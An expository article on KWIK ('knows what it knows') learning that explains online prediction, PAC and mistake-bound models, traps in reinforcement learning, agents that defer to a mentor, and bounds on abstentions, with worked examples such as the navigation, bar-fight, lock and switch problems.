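# KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning and agents that query a mentor

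## Online prediction, Bayesian agents and the option to ask

KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning is a model of machine learning in which a program must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know", and may give that reply only a limited number of times. Li, Littman and Walsh introduced it in *Knows What It Knows* (2008) with reinforcement learning in mind, where a program's own behaviour affects which examples it sees. Some idealised agents, which choose actions instead of answers, similarly let a mentor choose when the models of the world they find plausible do not justify an action. Both lines of work draw on online prediction theory, and the work on agents also draws on Bayesian statistics.

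### Predicting one input at a time

Online prediction has no separate training period. The learner receives an input, answers, may get feedback, and then receives the next input. Littlestone (1988) studied the yes-or-no version in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*. In each trial, the learner sees the values of a fixed number of attributes, each 0 or 1, predicts 0 or 1, and finds out whether the prediction was right. The same unknown rule, called the target function, determines the right answer in every trial. The learner starts only with a hypothesis class, the set of functions it considers possible.

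A setting is realizable when the hypothesis class contains the target function. If this assumption fails, the learner may reject every hypothesis or settle on a false one that has fit the observations so far. In a realizable setting, the learner can reason by elimination, because the true function always stays in the version space, which is the set of hypotheses that agree with everything observed. Littlestone takes the term "version space" from earlier work by Mitchell.

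One of Littlestone's examples has five attributes and five hypotheses, each of which copies one attribute. The attributes could be five switches, one of which controls a lamp. If switches 1 and 2 are up and the rest are down, two hypotheses predict light and three predict darkness, so the learner cannot be sure. If the lamp turns out to be lit, the version space shrinks to switches 1 and 2. A learner can also be sure of the answer to one input without knowing the whole function. If all five switches had been up instead, every hypothesis would have predicted light, and the learner could have answered with certainty without knowing which switch controlled the lamp.

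When outputs are noisy or real-valued, a learner usually cannot give exact answers with certainty, so guarantees come with two tolerances. The accuracy ε limits how far off an answer may be, and the confidence 1−δ is the probability that the guarantee holds. For a learner that estimates how often a biased coin lands heads, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 mean that the estimate is within five percentage points of the true value with probability at least 99%.

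### Labels first, or mistakes counted

KWIK combines two older models. The first is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant's learner receives examples from an arbitrary but fixed probability distribution, then produces a program for recognising the concept. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the program misses at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases. For the concepts Valiant treated, it also never accepts a negative case. Valiant used h for both the error and the chance of failure but noted that two separate parameters would be more precise, and later writers use ε and δ.

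In the PAC model, the learner receives all its labels (the correct answers) before it is tested. Suppose the hypothesis class H is finite, and call a hypothesis bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A given bad hypothesis fits m independent examples with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|·e^(−εm). This is at most δ once m reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. With a thousand hypotheses, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 231 labelled examples are enough, and the learner can then adopt any hypothesis that fits them all.

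This argument depends on the distribution staying fixed. Valiant illustrates it with an urn of marbles. If a large random sample contains no marble of some kind, that kind is probably rare, so not knowing about it will seldom matter. The reasoning fails if someone changes the urn's contents after the sample is drawn. An agent that acts on what it has learned does something similar, because its new behaviour takes it to places it never went before.

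The mistake-bound model, which Littlestone analysed, assumes no distribution over inputs. An adversary may choose the inputs and their order. The learner must answer every time and is judged by its total number of wrong answers in the worst case. Littlestone's halving algorithm answers with the majority of the version space. When that answer is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses were also wrong and are eliminated, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. For a thousand hypotheses, that is at most nine mistakes. For the five switches, it is at most two, and an adversary can force two on any deterministic learner by splitting the hypotheses two against three, declaring the learner's prediction wrong, and doing the same with the hypotheses that remain.

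Littlestone stated explicitly that such a bound does not limit when the mistakes occur, since the adversary can repeat one familiar input for as long as it likes before presenting a new one. The learner's answers also don't show how uncertain a prediction is. A prediction that the whole version space supports looks the same as one that won by three votes to two. This may be tolerable for a spam filter, but it is less so if someone intends to act on the prediction and one wrong answer would do serious harm.

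Li and colleagues' KWIK model takes its ban on inaccurate answers from PAC learning and its adversarial inputs from the mistake-bound model, but limits requests for labels instead of mistakes. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum describe a protocol in which a learner may both err and abstain. It includes both the mistake-bound model, where the learner may not abstain, and KWIK, where it may not err, as special cases. The three also note that the idea of abstaining instead of erring predates KWIK and appeared in the 1980s as "reliable learning".

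### Actions, rewards and traps

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions instead of giving answers. After each action, its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. The agent aims for a large total reward, usually discounted so that a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as one now, for some γ below 1. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1−γ rescales it so that a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth exactly 1. At γ = 0.99, the next hundred steps carry about 63% of the total weight.

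Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, an environment with a set of states in which the current state and the chosen action alone fix the probabilities of what comes next. Universal-AI researchers prefer a wider setting, in which the next observation may depend on the entire history. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give the example of an environment that pays 1 only if the agent's latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and that word correctly describes the number of the current timestep. No finite set of states can reproduce this. In a small Markov world, an easy way for an agent to stay safe is to copy what a careful person did in the same state. The wider setting rules this out because the same state hardly ever recurs in a complex world, as Cohen and Hutter (2020) observe in *Pessimism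 About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover the long-term reward it has lost. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example with two states and two actions. The agent starts in the first state and stays there, receiving a reward of 1 each time, as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to the second state and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. An agent that knows these rules can easily avoid *b*.

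Suppose there is also a mirror world, identical to the first except that a and b have changed places. Before its first action, the agent has seen nothing that could tell it which of the two worlds it is in. If it takes a with probability p, it falls into the trap at once with probability 1−p in the original world and p in the mirror world. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, and in that world the agent forgoes, on average, at least half of all later reward. Kosoy states the result in terms of regret, the gap between the reward that the best policy would have earned and the reward that the agent earns. A learning algorithm normally counts as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average regret per step approaches zero. Here every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of steps in at least one of the two worlds. The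 first action reveals which world the agent is in, but if that action was wrong, the agent is already trapped and cannot use the information. A cleverer algorithm or more computing power would not help, because the agent cannot safely find out by experiment which action leads to the trap.

Learning theorists have mostly avoided the difficulty. Some assume that the environment contains no traps. A common version is ergodicity, which means the agent can get from any state to any other, so that, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter put it, "every mistake can be recovered from". Others divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or judge each episode only from its starting state. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed to meet the episodic standard for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) finds that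 nearly all work on sequential decisions assumes errors are recoverable, and rejects that assumption for settings where a single action can be catastrophic.

Asymptotic optimality can hide the loss from falling into a trap. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected reward approaches that of the best policy over time, but the usual definition compares the two from the agent's current situation. An agent in a trap meets this standard because the best policy would do equally badly from there.

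Kosoy concludes that only prior knowledge about the environment can solve the problem. Someone can specify that knowledge mathematically, which is hard when it is complex or partly intuitive, or the agent can get it from a person while it runs.

### Bayesian mixtures and universal AI

A Bayesian agent represents its prior knowledge as a probability distribution over world-models, which are hypotheses about how observations and rewards depend on the history of interaction. Each model ν in the agent's class has a prior weight w(ν) > 0, and the weights sum to 1. After a history h, the posterior weight w(ν | h) is proportional to w(ν) times the probability that ν assigns to the observations and rewards in h, given the agent's actions. The agent predicts using the Bayesian mixture, which is the average of the models' predictions weighted by w(ν | h).

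*AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, presents the procedure as a generalisation of Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation. A model's weight falls to zero if something happens that the model gave probability zero. If all the models make definite predictions, each observation either rules a model out or leaves it in, and the models with positive weight are exactly the version space. Probabilistic models lose weight more gradually. Suppose one model gives a lever a two in three chance of paying out, a second gives it a one in three chance, and their prior weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Each payout doubles the odds in favour of the first model, so after four payouts in a row its weight is 0.64 and the second model's is 0.36.

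The class may be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every member can then have positive weight, for instance 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... The halving argument still works if the models make definite yes-or-no predictions and the learner gives whichever answer has more weight behind it among the models not yet ruled out. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight but none of the true model's, so if the true model has prior weight w, the learner makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, or ten when w is 1/1024. This bound is finite for each model, but no single bound covers every model in an infinite class, because the weights get arbitrarily close to zero.

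Universal AI extends this to a class that contains every computable environment, that is, every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, which is why it is called universal. The class is infinite but countable, because each environment corresponds to a finite program. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the theory as a union of sequential decision theory, Bayesian inference and algorithmic information theory. Its central agent, AIXI, starts from the Solomonoff prior, which favours environments with short programs, and chooses actions to maximise expected reward under the resulting mixture. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that this assumes little about the world, whose states may be infinite in number and partly hidden, and which may contain traps.

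Realizability is a mild assumption with a class this large, and Cohen and Hutter call it innocuous. But the size of the class also makes the posterior harder to compute, and they concede that they cannot ensure it is tractable in the general case. Such agents are therefore theoretical idealisations rather than practical programs, though researchers have built rough approximations.

A broad class of environments does not protect an agent from traps, however. A class that contains every computable environment contains both Kosoy's two-state world and its mirror image, and an agent that gives the two equal weight can only guess which one it is in. The data that would correct a Bayesian agent's beliefs come from the actions it takes. *AIXIjs* reports that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth, but that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because it may forever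 avoid an action it wrongly thinks is poor. More exploration can fix this, but it may also lead the agent into a trap.

The agent can also avoid the trap by asking for help. If the agent in Kosoy's example has a mentor who never enters the trap, it can let the mentor make the first move. The mentor takes a, the reward of 1 continues, and because the two worlds disagree about what a does, the mirror world's weight drops to zero. After this one request, the agent can safely act alone forever. But this example has a perfect mentor and only two hypotheses. With richer classes, noisy observations and less reliable help, it is far from clear how many requests an agent will need, or whether the number is bounded. KWIK theory studies this problem for predictions, where each abstention uses up a label but leaves the world unchanged. The open questions are what guarantees are possible in that setting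 and whether they extend to an agent that can decline to act.

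## What a KWIK learner promises

Li and colleagues motivate KWIK with a small navigation problem in which a learner fits all of its data perfectly and still keeps an agent on the wrong route forever.

### Three routes and an unknown weight vector

An agent repeatedly travels from the same start to the same destination by a top, middle or bottom path. Each edge on the map has a vector of three numbers, which the agent can read in advance. The cost of crossing an edge is the dot product of its vector with a weight vector w = [1, 2, 0]. The agent does not know w and finds out an edge's cost only by crossing it. All three paths start with four edges marked [1, 1, 1], each with a cost of 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and then diverge.

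| Path | Edges after the first four | True cost | Guesser's estimate after one trip | KWIK learner's answer after one trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1], [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 | ⊥ |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1], [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

On its first trip the agent knows nothing about costs, so it takes the middle path, which has the fewest edges. It learns that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. These two facts fix the first weight at 1 and the sum of the other two at 2, but they don't determine the other two individually. A standard least-squares fit must still return a single weight vector. If it breaks the tie by choosing the vector with the smallest length, it returns [1, 1, 1], which fits both observations exactly. By this estimate the top path costs 14, so the agent takes the middle path again and observes the same costs. Since these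 never contradict the estimate, the agent keeps taking the middle path, which costs 13, even though there is a path that costs 12.

A KWIK learner instead checks whether the data determine the cost of each edge. The vector [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2 whatever w is, and [0, 0, 0] must cost 0. The learner can therefore predict that the bottom path costs 14, although the agent has never taken it. But [0, 0, 1] is not a linear combination of the vectors seen so far. The weight vectors [1, 2, 0] and [1, 0, 2] both fit the first trip, and the top path costs 12 under one and 16 under the other. The learner therefore outputs ⊥ for edges with the vector [0, 0, 1].

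The agent provisionally assumes that the unknown edges cost nothing, which makes the top path look cheapest, and tries it on the second trip. It observes that [0, 0, 1] does cost 0. It can now solve for w and calculate the cost of any edge exactly, so it stays on the top path. In general, each trip either follows a cheapest path or reveals the cost of a vector that is linearly independent of the earlier ones. With vectors of length d, the second outcome can happen at most d times, so the agent takes at most d needlessly expensive trips, and in this example it takes one.

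### The protocol and the guarantee

The KWIK learner in this example is only the part of the agent that predicts costs. Li and colleagues define its task without mentioning agents at all. There is a set X of possible inputs, a set Y of possible outputs, and a hypothesis class H of functions from X to Y. The learner and its environment both know H, the accuracy ε and the parameter δ. The environment secretly picks a target function h* from H, and the run then repeats three steps:

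1. The environment picks an input x and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner gives an answer ŷ, which is either an output from Y or ⊥.
3. If the answer was ⊥, the learner observes the correct output y = h*(x) or a noisy version of it. Otherwise it observes nothing.

Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, sets out the guarantee as it stands in the longer journal version of the KWIK paper, from 2011. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1, both of the following must hold with probability at least 1−δ over the whole run:

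- Every answer other than ⊥ is accurate: |ŷ − y| < ε.
- The learner answers ⊥ at most B(ε, δ, dim(H)) times, where B is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and dim(H).

Here dim(H) is a measure of the class's size or complexity, such as the number of hypotheses if H is finite. The 2008 paper also allows an error of exactly ε, which makes no practical difference.

The noise in step 3 can take two forms. If y is a probability, the learner may see a 1 with probability y and a 0 otherwise. If y is a quantity, it may see y plus a random error that averages zero. In both cases the guarantee applies to y, not to the noisy observation. For example, a learner that reports a fair coin's chance of heads as 0.5 is accurate, even though it can't predict the next toss.

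The environment may choose each input adversarially, after seeing everything the learner has done. This condition suits reinforcement learning, where an agent's own behaviour affects which inputs come next. A guarantee that holds against an adversary holds for every input sequence, including those the agent's behaviour produces. The drawback is that the learner cannot rely on getting convenient examples, and its last ⊥ could come at any time, as the last mistake can under a mistake bound.

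The learner sees the correct output only after it answers ⊥. Balsubramani compares abstaining to a general practitioner referring a patient with ambiguous symptoms to a specialist. Under the KWIK rule, the doctor hears the specialist's diagnosis after a referral but never hears how an unreferred patient fared. A learner that gives a wrong answer therefore does not find out from that answer, and it cannot refine its estimates while it answers. For example, a learner estimating a coin's probability of heads sees no further tosses once it begins to state a probability. Sayedi and colleagues instead reveal the correct output after every step. Balsubramani notes that this is still consistent with KWIK as long as the learner makes no mistakes. This is easy to see without noise, because a learner that was already certain of the output gains nothing from hearing it, but with noisy observations the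 extra data would help.

The limit on abstentions must hold even if h* lies outside H, although the answers need not be accurate then. A learner with the wrong hypothesis class therefore cannot avoid errors by saying ⊥ forever. It will eventually run out of abstentions and have to answer, perhaps wrongly, and it will receive no corrections to those answers.

This guarantee is usually called "mistake-free," but it allows errors smaller than ε and a probability of at most δ that the run fails, meaning that at least one answer has a larger error. The bound δ covers the whole run, however long it lasts. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a hundred answers would contain at least one wrong one with probability 63%. A KWIK learner with δ = 0.01 keeps that probability at 1% or less, whether it gives a hundred answers or a million. The definition doesn't limit how many answers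 go wrong in a failed run, or how badly. Some learners never fail when observations are noise-free and H contains the truth. The learner in the navigation problem is one of these, because each of its answers follows by algebra from costs the agent has observed.

### Knowing in advance and finding out afterwards

The 2011 version also compares KWIK with the mistake-bound model by treating each as a game between the learner and the environment. The difference is easiest to see with yes-or-no outputs and no noise. In each round the environment chooses an input and the learner responds. The environment then declares the correct output, which can be any that at least one hypothesis in the version space supports. Deciding this late gives the environment no unfair advantage over a deterministic learner, because it could have worked out all its moves beforehand and fixed a target function to match.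 In the mistake-bound game the learner must say yes or no, and gets a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. In the KWIK game it may also say ⊥, for a penalty of 1, but it loses the game if it gives a single wrong answer.

If the hypotheses in the version space disagree about an input, the KWIK learner's only safe move is ⊥, because the environment can declare the opposite of whatever the learner answers. If they all agree, the environment has to declare the output they share, so the learner can safely give it. The KWIK learner therefore has to work out whether its answer would be a guess before it moves. A mistake-bound learner doesn't, because it always names an output and learns from the environment's reply whether it was wrong.

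This can make a KWIK learner abstain many times on an easy problem. Sayedi and colleagues consider a class in which each function outputs yes for exactly one input. An example is a lock with eight possible codes, where the learner must predict whether a given code opens it. A mistake-bound learner can answer no until the right code comes up. It makes at most one mistake, because after that it knows the answer for every code. A KWIK learner can't answer no to an untried code, because that code might be the right one. If the wrong codes all come first, it answers ⊥ seven times, though no would have been correct each time. It then knows that the eighth code opens the lock without testing it. For codes of n binary digits, a KWIK learner can abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times, while a mistake-bound learner still makes at most one mistake.

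A KWIK learner can therefore be converted into a mistake-bound learner, but the reverse conversion doesn't work. Balsubramani converts a KWIK learner that outputs ⊥ at most B times by having it guess on those occasions instead. Its other answers are already right, so it makes at most B mistakes. A mistake-bound learner would have to replace its wrong guesses with ⊥ to become a KWIK learner, but it can't identify them until it gets feedback from the environment.

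### Related models of abstention

Rivest and Sloan (1988) introduced "reliable learning" in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. Their learner studies labelled examples from a fixed but unknown distribution, then outputs a program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The program must never misclassify, and with probability at least 1−δ it must say "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of cases, weighted by how often they occur. Here ε limits how often the program abstains, whereas in KWIK it limits the size of an error. In one of their examples, the concept to learn is the American tax rule on who counts as a dependant. The program may say "I don't know" about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died, because such people are rare. Rarity doesn't excuse a KWIK learner in the same way, because an adversary can present one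 unusual case after another and every ⊥ counts.

Later writers have called this model reliable and probably useful (RPU) learning, and *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) also lists the names "perfect selective classification" and "confident learning". The model is demanding even though the distribution stays fixed. According to *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019), no RPU learner can learn a class as simple as rectangles in two or more dimensions.

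Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of candidate answers that misses the correct one no more often than a chosen rate, such as 5%. KWIK does not allow errors at a regular rate. The standard conformal guarantee also assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and an adversary can easily violate this. Some newer methods drop the assumption. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies a learner that may decline to answer an adversary who adapts to its past decisions. In one simulation, a language model played the adversary and picked trivia questions to make the learner accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

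The survey *Online Learning* (2018) describes selective sampling as a setting in which the learner always predicts first and then decides whether to see the label. A wrong prediction counts as a mistake whether or not the learner asks for the label. Li and colleagues point out that selective sampling algorithms request labels at random and limit only the expected number of mistakes, so they do not meet the KWIK standard as they stand. The first open problem in the 2008 paper was whether these algorithms could be modified to meet it.

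In apple tasting, the learner cannot say "I don't know". It predicts 0 or 1 and sees the true label only if it predicted 1 (*Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, 2026), much as one can tell whether an apple is good only by biting into it. To get information, it must therefore predict 1 and risk a mistake, while a KWIK learner can ask for the label without making a prediction.

Other models assign a loss to abstention. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) use a fixed loss c for each abstention and, in the simplest case, a loss of 1 for each wrong prediction. At c = 0.2, predicting has a lower expected loss than abstaining whenever the chance of error is below 20%, so a good learner will make mistakes regularly. They measure regret against the best of a set of experts, each combining a predictor with an abstention rule, and do not assume realizability. The learner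 sees the label only if it predicts, which is the reverse of KWIK's feedback rule. One of their examples is a voice assistant that says it did not understand and therefore never learns whether the answer it withheld was right. They remark that if the learner saw the label in every round, KWIK would be the special case in which a mistake has infinite loss and an abstention has a finite loss.

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) keeps the KWIK feedback rule. Its motivating example is a device such as a smart speaker, which can classify a request itself or send it to a more accurate model on a server, and which gets a reliable label only when it sends the request on. But the paper allows some mistakes and doesn't assume that any function in the class gets every label right. The learner may therefore have good reason to go on abstaining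 indefinitely, whereas a KWIK learner stops abstaining once it has learned enough.

A KWIK learner can update only after abstentions, but an algorithm in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) updates its version space only after mistakes. In the paper's setting, an adversary inserts inputs among ordinary ones drawn from a fixed distribution, and this algorithm is for the case where the learner knows that distribution. The algorithm tracks a numerical measure of the ambiguity left in the version space. It abstains only if each of the two possible labels would leave more than three quarters of that ambiguity. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so a mistake removes at least a quarter.

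## How many times a KWIK learner must abstain

A KWIK learner gets one label each time it abstains, so the number of abstentions it needs depends on how much it can infer from each label. Sometimes a label gives it no information about other inputs, but in the navigation problem it can calculate the cost of every possible edge from three suitable labels.

### Finite sets of inputs or hypotheses

The simplest algorithm in Li and colleagues' 2008 paper is memorization. The learner keeps a list of the inputs it has seen, with their outputs. If the next input is on the list, the learner repeats the stored output. If not, it abstains and stores the output it observes. It abstains at most once per input, so its KWIK bound is |X|, the number of possible inputs. Memorization needs a finite set of inputs and noise-free observations but assumes nothing about the target function.

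The enumeration algorithm keeps a version space, the set of hypotheses in the class H that fit every label seen so far. It answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it abstains, sees the label, and discards every hypothesis that the label contradicts. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis but never the true function, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

Li and colleagues compare the two algorithms with a story about a bar that has n regular patrons. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner sees who has come in and wants to predict whether a fight will break out, but doesn't know which patrons play the two roles. With ten patrons there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups, so memorization may abstain 1,024 times. There are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration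 abstains at most 89 times. (The 2008 paper gives n(n−1), or 90, for this example, one more than its own general formula.)

Suppose three of the ten patrons are in the bar and the owner abstains. If a fight breaks out, the instigator is one of those three and the peacemaker is one of the seven who are absent, which leaves 21 of the 90 possible pairs. If there is no fight, the owner can rule out those 21 pairs, and 69 remain.

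The true worst case is therefore below 89. A group of g patrons separates g(10−g) pairs from the rest, which is at least nine unless the bar is empty or full. The first quiet night on which the owner abstains therefore removes at least nine pairs, so the owner can never abstain more than 81 times. Sayedi and colleagues give a condition under which |H| − 1 is exact. For every set of two or more hypotheses in the class, some input must make exactly one of them disagree with all the others. The possible codes of a lock meet this condition, since trying a code isolates the hypothesis that it is the right one. Threshold rules, which answer yes up to some cut-off and no beyond it, also meet it. The bar problem does not, because no group of patrons isolates a single pair while all the pairs are still possible.

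A KWIK bound limits the number of abstentions, not computing time. Enumeration has to evaluate every remaining hypothesis on every input, which is easy for 90 pairs of patrons but impractical when the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Numerical outputs and noise

When outputs are numbers, a learner can succeed with few abstentions even if both X and H are infinite. Noise-free linear functions of d variables, such as the edge costs in the navigation problem, have a KWIK bound of d, because the learner must abstain only when an input is linearly independent of the earlier ones.

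Li and colleagues add a geometric example in which the target function gives the distance from each input, a point in the plane, to a hidden point c. The first label places c on a circle around the first input. The second gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, leaving two candidates for c. Both candidates are the same distance from any point on the line through the two inputs, so the learner can answer for inputs on that line without knowing which candidate is right. A third label, from an input off the line, identifies c. An adversary can delay the third abstention indefinitely by showing only points on the line, but it can't force a fourth. In d dimensions the bound is d + 1.

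These bounds rely on exact labels. The simplest noisy problem is to learn the probability p that a biased coin lands heads. There is only one input, and if the learner could observe p itself, it would abstain once. Instead it sees a single toss after each abstention, and it must abstain until the average of the tosses is reliable. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the probability that the average of T tosses misses p by more than ε at no more than 2e^(−2Tε²). This is at most δ once T reaches

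(1/2ε²) ln(2/δ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives 50 × ln 40, or about 184.4, so the learner abstains 185 times and reports the average from then on. Greater accuracy requires many more additional abstentions than greater confidence. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the number to 738, while cutting δ to 0.01 raises it only to 265.

Noise greatly increases the number of abstentions needed to learn linear functions. Li and colleagues cite an algorithm by Strehl and Littman with a KWIK bound of Õ(d³/ε⁴), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. For three variables and ε = 0.1, d³/ε⁴ is 270,000, ignoring those factors and any constants, compared with three abstentions without noise. Halving ε multiplies this figure by 16.

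The algorithm estimates the weights by least squares, but it answers only if the new input passes two tests. First, there must be enough earlier observations close to the input for their errors to average out. Second, the earlier inputs must vary enough in the directions that affect the prediction. Both tests would matter if edge costs in the navigation problem carried random errors. One crossing each of a [1, 1, 1] edge and a [1, 0, 0] edge would no longer be enough to determine the cost of [0, 1, 1], because the difference between the two observed costs would contain both errors. After enough crossings of each, the errors would mostly cancel and the algorithm could answer. But no number of those crossings would let it answer for [0, 0, 1], since they don't separate the second weight from the third.

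Li and colleagues had no bound for a noisy version of the distance problem. They left open whether any general method could turn a noise-free KWIK algorithm into one that tolerates noise.

### Building a learner from smaller ones

If the inputs fall into k unrelated groups, an input-partition learner runs one KWIK sub-learner per group and sends each input to the sub-learner for its group. The sub-learners' abstentions add up, and so do their probabilities of failure, so each sub-learner has to use δ/k in place of δ. For ten coins with ε = 0.1 and an overall δ of 0.05, each coin takes 300 abstentions instead of 185, for a total of 3,000. An agent that estimates separate probabilities for every action in every state uses this construction.

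In other problems the learner doesn't know which kind of function it faces. Suppose the target belongs to one of k classes, each with its own KWIK learner, and observations are noise-free. The union algorithm shows every input to all k sub-learners. If they all give the same answer, it returns that answer. Otherwise it abstains, then passes the correct output to the sub-learners that abstained and permanently removes any that gave a wrong answer.

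In the paper's example, the target is a function of one number x. It is either the distance |x − c| from an unknown point c or a straight line mx + b. Each class has a KWIK bound of 2. The run goes as follows:

| Input | Distance learner | Line learner | Union algorithm | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 2 |
| 8 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 5/3 | ⊥ | 3 |

After two labels, the only distance function that fits has c = 4, and the only line that fits has slope 1/3 and intercept 4/3. Each sub-learner can therefore predict without abstaining, but their predictions differ at x = 1. The third label eliminates the line learner, and from then on the union algorithm answers every input with |x − 4|. The line learner's wrong prediction didn't break the KWIK rules, because the true function was outside its class.

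Each time the union algorithm abstains, either a sub-learner has abstained or the algorithm removes a sub-learner. It never removes the true class's learner, so the total number of abstentions is at most the sum of the sub-learners' bounds plus k − 1. In the example this bound is five, but the algorithm abstained only three times because the two sub-learners abstained on the same inputs. The 2008 paper prints the formula with 1 − k instead of k − 1, which must be a slip. If every class contained a single function, no sub-learner would ever abstain and the printed bound would be negative, whereas k − 1 correctly gives the enumeration bound.

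With noisy observations, one bad prediction does not prove that a sub-learner has the wrong class. Li and colleagues' noisy union algorithm therefore compares sub-learners over many rounds. With two sub-learners, the algorithm runs each with a tolerance of ε/4. If their predictions differ by at most ε, it predicts the midpoint, which is within 3ε/4 of the truth. If they differ by more, it abstains and adds each sub-learner's squared error to that sub-learner's running total. In these rounds, the sub-learner with the right class is off by at most ε/4 and the other by more than 3ε/4, so the other's total grows faster, by more than ε²/2 a round on average. After on the order of (1/ε²) ln(1/δ) disagreements, the algorithm can safely drop the sub-learner with the larger total. With k classes, these comparisons add on the order of (k/ε²) ln(k/δ) abstentions to those of the sub-learners.

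### What it costs never to be wrong

All the bounds so far are manageable, but some classes that look easy have no manageable KWIK bound. The standard example is the class of conjunctions, rules that are true only if all of certain variables are true. An alarm follows such a rule if it is wired to some of n switches and sounds only when all of those switches are on.

A learner that may make mistakes can start by assuming that all n switches matter, and predict silence unless every switch that might matter is on. It errs only when the alarm sounds after it has predicted silence. The switches that were off then cannot matter, so the learner rules them out. Each mistake rules out at least one more switch, so it makes at most n mistakes. If the rule may also require some switches to be off, the same method gives the bound of n + 1 mistakes that Li and colleagues quote.

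The adversary can force a KWIK learner to abstain repeatedly by showing the settings in order of how many switches are on, starting with none, and reporting silence every time. With three switches, the order could be 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101 and 011, where 1 means on and 0 means off. At 110, the rule "switches 1 and 2" predicts an alarm and is still possible, because no earlier setting had both switches on. The rule "all three switches" predicts silence, so the learner has to abstain. The label then eliminates only "switches 1 and 2", because the earlier labels have already eliminated every other rule that predicts an alarm at 110. Every setting on the list forces an abstention and eliminates one rule in the same way, so the learner abstains seven times before "all three switches" is the only rule left.

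For n switches, the count is 2ⁿ − 1. There are 2ⁿ possible rules, so this equals |H| − 1, and no algorithm can improve on enumeration. With 20 switches, a learner that may guess makes at most 20 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain 1,048,575 times. The 2008 paper states that a KWIK learner may need Ω(2^(n/2)) abstentions, meaning at least a constant multiple of 2^(n/2). The 2011 version gives the stronger bound Ω(2ⁿ), which the strategy above achieves.

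The gap arises because silence reveals so little. An alarm shows that none of the switches that were off matter, but silence shows only that at least one of those switches does. The guessing learner can predict silence every time without being penalized when it is right, and it learns from the rare alarms it failed to predict. The KWIK learner may not predict silence just because it seems likely, so it uses up an abstention on every uninformative label.

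### Permitting a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues asked how much the number of abstentions falls if the learner may make up to k mistakes. Their protocol reveals every label, so the learner knows when it has made a mistake.

With one mistake allowed (k = 1) and a finite class H of yes-or-no functions, the learner counts how many surviving hypotheses predict yes and how many predict no for each input. If the smaller group has at least √|H| members, the learner abstains, and the correct answer eliminates at least √|H| hypotheses whichever group is wrong. This can happen at most √|H| times. Otherwise, the learner predicts with the majority. If that prediction is wrong, only the smaller group survives, and enumeration can then identify the right function with fewer than √|H| further abstentions. The total is at most 2√|H| abstentions. With k mistakes allowed, a similar scheme needs at most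 (k+1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions.

They point out that this is the puzzle of the eggs and the tall building in another form. Someone has to find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, the only reliable method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. With two eggs and 100 floors, the person can drop the first egg from floors 10, 20, 30 and so on until it breaks, then use the second to test the nine floors in between. This takes at most 19 drops. Shrinking the steps on the way up, so that the first drops are from floors 14, 27 and 39, reduces the worst case to 14 drops.

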